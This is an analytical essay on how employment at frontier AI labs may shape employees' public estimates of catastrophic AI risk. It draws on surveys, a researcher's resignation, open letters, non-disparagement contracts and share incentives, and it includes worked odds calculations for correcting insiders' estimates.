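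Sacher and colleagues asked about five topics: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and how easily people who lose their jobs will find new ones. They did not ask about catastrophe. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a second Anthropic report from the same day, covers hiring and output, but it helps explain the staff's expectations. By August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, so the staff had far more experience of such systems than almost anyone else.

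In both groups surveyed, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the groups probably disagree about how capable AI will become, not about how the labor market works.

Employees of AI labs could give higher estimates of catastrophic risk than outsiders simply because they expect extremely capable AI sooner. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 90% chance of such AI by some date, and an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance. Both think that it would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived, and that weaker AI would have none. The employee's estimate of the risk is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the outsider's is 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. The employee's estimate is more than twice as high, even though they agree about how dangerous the technology is. To find out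 whether this happens, a survey would have to ask both how likely such AI is to arrive by that date and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does.

### A resignation and its supporters

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

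Researchers had resigned from AI labs with similar warnings before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that this case was unusual because people who still worked at Anthropic supported the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). He wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

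Later that month Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released videos of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, compared the labs to racers wearing blindfolds.

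| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% within a decade | AI killing all humans |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Machine learning researchers, 2022 survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or something similarly severe |

The estimate for Amodei comes from Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and Nolan gives the one from 2022.

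The three people from labs gave at least double the researchers' median, but that does not make them unusual. In the larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question, and Hubinger and Nanda would have fitted easily into that group. They also work on safety, so a fair comparison would be with safety researchers at universities, many of whom are very worried too.

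The statements show that people can work at a frontier lab and still see a high risk from the technology, and say so. They are poor evidence that lab employees see more risk than other experts do, because nobody knows what the thousands of colleagues who posted nothing would have said.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, provides a broader sample of opinion. The 1,171 employees of several AI companies who had signed it agreed that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The number of signatures later passed 1,300, but Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees a few months after the statement, so most lab staff did not sign. The signatories may also have disagreed about the size of the risk, since someone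 who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both call it real.

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a poll in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. Because this is a total for the whole field, it does not show how employers affect researchers' views. It also measures a policy preference, which can differ considerably from a belief about danger. About half of the nuclear scientists of the 1990s, for example, recommended a stricter safety standard than their own view of the science implied.

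### Seniority

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, AI labs differ from NASA, where managers gave far lower estimates of risk than engineers did, and from the Alberta oil industry, where senior people more often played down human influence on the climate.

His remark is one employee's impression, but other evidence supports it. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% does not suggest that he, as chief executive, is calmer than his staff. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

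Selection would be enough to produce the pattern at Anthropic. The earliest employees have had the most time to rise, and most of them came from the safety community. Senior staff may also know more about unreleased models, or feel freer to talk about danger because they are unlikely to be fired for it. Comparing senior and junior employees who joined in the same year would separate selection from the other two explanations.

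### How employees see their own lab

Coxon, who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

That belief fits the older research, which predicts that people will see a technology as high risk but their own employer as a low-risk operator of it. The belief also gives a worried employee a reason to stay. However, Coxon's account is secondhand, and he gave it while explaining why he had stopped believing this.

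The serving employees included their own labs in their assessments. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Pachocki included OpenAI when he said that no lab had solved the problem. It would be surprising if staff at a chemical company said publicly that nobody there knew how to make its main future product safe. Still, both men were describing a technical problem that all labs share, and a person can think it is unsolved while also thinking that their own lab will handle it best.

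Their support for Coxon also had limits. He had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but Hubinger's "Jacob is correct here" introduced a statement about how dangerous AI could be, and Marks blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors, which apply to every developer. The employees who stayed thus agreed with Coxon about the technology but were more reserved about their employer. An expression effect would produce this pattern, since criticizing AI in general is less risky for an employee than criticizing her own managers. A sincere difference of opinion about Anthropic would produce it too, and would also explain why Coxon resigned and they did not.

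Outsiders are divided over Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. A person could believe that because they think Anthropic is careless or because they think it is ahead, and only the first reason is a judgment of how well it handles risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, judged its safety culture "relatively strong" but still inadequate. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he also argued that people will see the company as promising if they expect good operations and sincere concern to be enough for safety, but not if they expect the problem to be much harder. On that view, technology risk and operator risk are hard to separate even in principle.

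The prediction about trust in management has the least evidence. Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that by the time she left in 2024, its teams had become more isolated from each other and it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction. Former employees are the most likely to have lost trust, so even if a survey found very high trust among current staff, this could partly be because distrustful colleagues had left. The clearest case is the founding of Anthropic, when a group of people who distrusted OpenAI's leaders left to form a company led by people they trusted.

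### Whether the warnings are publicity

Some critics doubt that the warnings are evidence of perceived risk, because they may serve to make AI products seem powerful to investors. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, raised this possibility when executives joined the calls for a slowdown, but her argument does not depend on it. She wrote that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes, and that it came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. China called the campaign a Cold War tactic, according to the TechRadar article *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026).

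Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt". In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, he claimed that executives and senior researchers who expressed fear in private chose milder words for the press. Employees in the Palisade videos also insisted that they were sincere. These denials are weak evidence, because someone who was marketing would deny it too. Costly actions, such as the mortgage specialists' house purchases, are better evidence. Coxon acted in ways that someone marketing the company normally would not. He gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies two months before its shares went on sale to the public, and on the day they did, he spoke to protesters outside its headquarters.

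The publicity theory explains the behavior of companies better than that of individuals. A company can give the public a distorted picture of what its staff think without asking anyone to lie. If some employees are sincerely frightened and others are not, the company can tolerate warnings from the frightened ones when those warnings are useful and discourage them otherwise.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is a poor guide to what its managers believe, since companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. But the company's formal statements were consistent with its researchers' warnings, whereas ExxonMobil's advertisements had cast doubt on what its scientists were writing.

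The companies did not call the warnings false. In September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed. Executives at both companies also argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, even though their failures can be more serious. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the labs' version of pacing amounted to not speeding up a lot, and that companies doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

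### Contracts, colleagues and shares

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

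Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign the agreement. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. In June 2024 he told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, far higher than Hubinger's or Nanda's figure. The agreement could have distorted the public record of opinion inside OpenAI by silencing moderately worried people who were unwilling to risk their equity. The former employees who spoke freely would then have been too few to represent that opinion, and probably the most alarmed.

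The same month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

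All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, while five of the seven who had left gave their names. Nanda, at DeepMind, was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. An expression effect would show up in a comparison of signed and anonymous answers. These signatures are about the closest available evidence to such a comparison, and they suggest that the effect existed at OpenAI in 2024. However, the numbers are tiny, and people who sign a letter about the fear of retaliation are not a typical sample.

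Two years later, hundreds of current employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Fear of retaliation may have declined, but the later statement was also much easier to sign. It criticized no company, addressed its request to the government instead of employers, and had the support of OpenAI's chief scientist and of Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Some employees may have felt pressure to sign because leaders like these had.

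Informal pressure can remain after the contracts have changed. Employees in the Palisade videos said that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. A researcher who hopes for promotion might therefore talk about risk less (an expression effect) and might eventually think about it less too (socialization).

Shares give employees another reason to be cautious about public warnings. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, though its value then fell toward $1 trillion. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares that they receive over several years. An employee might own $2 million of shares and be due to receive another $2 million if she stays. If a public warning from her cut the company's value by 1%, she would lose $40,000. If she were dismissed for it, she would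 lose the $2 million she had not yet received. A fall in the share price is therefore probably a smaller deterrent than the fear of dismissal, which existed before the company went public.

A flotation can make it easier for employees to speak publicly about risks. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so an employee may own valuable shares and still need her salary. Once she can sell them, she can afford to leave. If worried employees do leave, the public may hear more warnings from former Anthropic employees, while the average remaining employee becomes less worried. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only about two weeks by early December, too short a time to see either effect.

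### Correcting an insider's estimate

If an employee of a frontier lab publicly puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, her job may have lowered her estimate, and she may be more worried than the colleagues who kept quiet. Readers can correct for both effects if they know the size of each.

Odds are the easiest way to do it. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If working at the lab halved the odds she would otherwise have given, her original odds were 2 to 9:

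$$\frac{2}{2+9}\approx 18\%$$

Now suppose instead that the job had no effect, but that worried employees are twice as likely to speak as the others. If the odds among speakers are therefore double those among the staff as a whole, the staff's odds are 1 to 18:

$$\frac{1}{1+18}\approx 5\%$$

The 18% is what this employee would think if she worked elsewhere. Her colleagues' average estimate is 5%, which doesn't show that her own estimate is wrong.

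The 5% is also the largest correction that a factor of two allows. It applies exactly only if employees are either certain of catastrophe or certain there will be none. With more realistic opinions the correction is smaller. If half of the staff would say 14% and the other half 2%, and the first half are twice as likely to speak, the average among speakers is:

$$\frac{2\times 14+1\times 2}{3}=10\%$$

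The true average of the staff in that case is 8%.

No study has measured either factor. The gaps among toxicologists can't be used for the first, because they are differences in how many people agreed with a statement and may come entirely from selection. Even the direction of the first factor is uncertain, since colleagues at a lab full of people from the safety community might raise a newcomer's estimate. If they doubled her odds, an insider who says 10% would say about 5% elsewhere, whereas she would say about 18% if the job had halved them. Correcting the odds by a factor of two or less can therefore turn an insider's 10% into anything from about 5% to 18%. If the job halved the odds and selective speaking doubled them, the two effects would cancel and leave 10%.

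Readers can do better by asking about the particular estimate:

- Which risk does it describe? Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society, as Scribner notes. Hubinger's 10% is about future systems, and he called the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams. Wording matters even when the outcome stays the same. In the 2022 survey, the median was 5% for extinction or a similar disaster from AI in general, but 10% when the question specified that people had lost control of AI. The second outcome is only one form of the first, so it can't really be more likely.
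- Was it public or anonymous? It is natural to assume that publicity favors alarming numbers, but it may do the reverse. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of people who work on the problem, one participant suggested that asking for named, public answers could have selected for lower estimates.
- Who had the chance to answer? The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which is low, but its organizers wrote to a defined list of people and took steps to reduce bias from those who did not reply. Nobody drew up a list of lab employees before Hubinger and Marks posted on X.
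- What does the speaker stand to lose or gain? An employee may have unvested shares, a promotion or the goodwill of colleagues at stake. A former employee may have none of these, but could now run an organization that depends on donors who are worried about AI.

Even good answers to all four questions would not show whether anyone can estimate the risk reliably, which is a more basic problem. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has himself put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".
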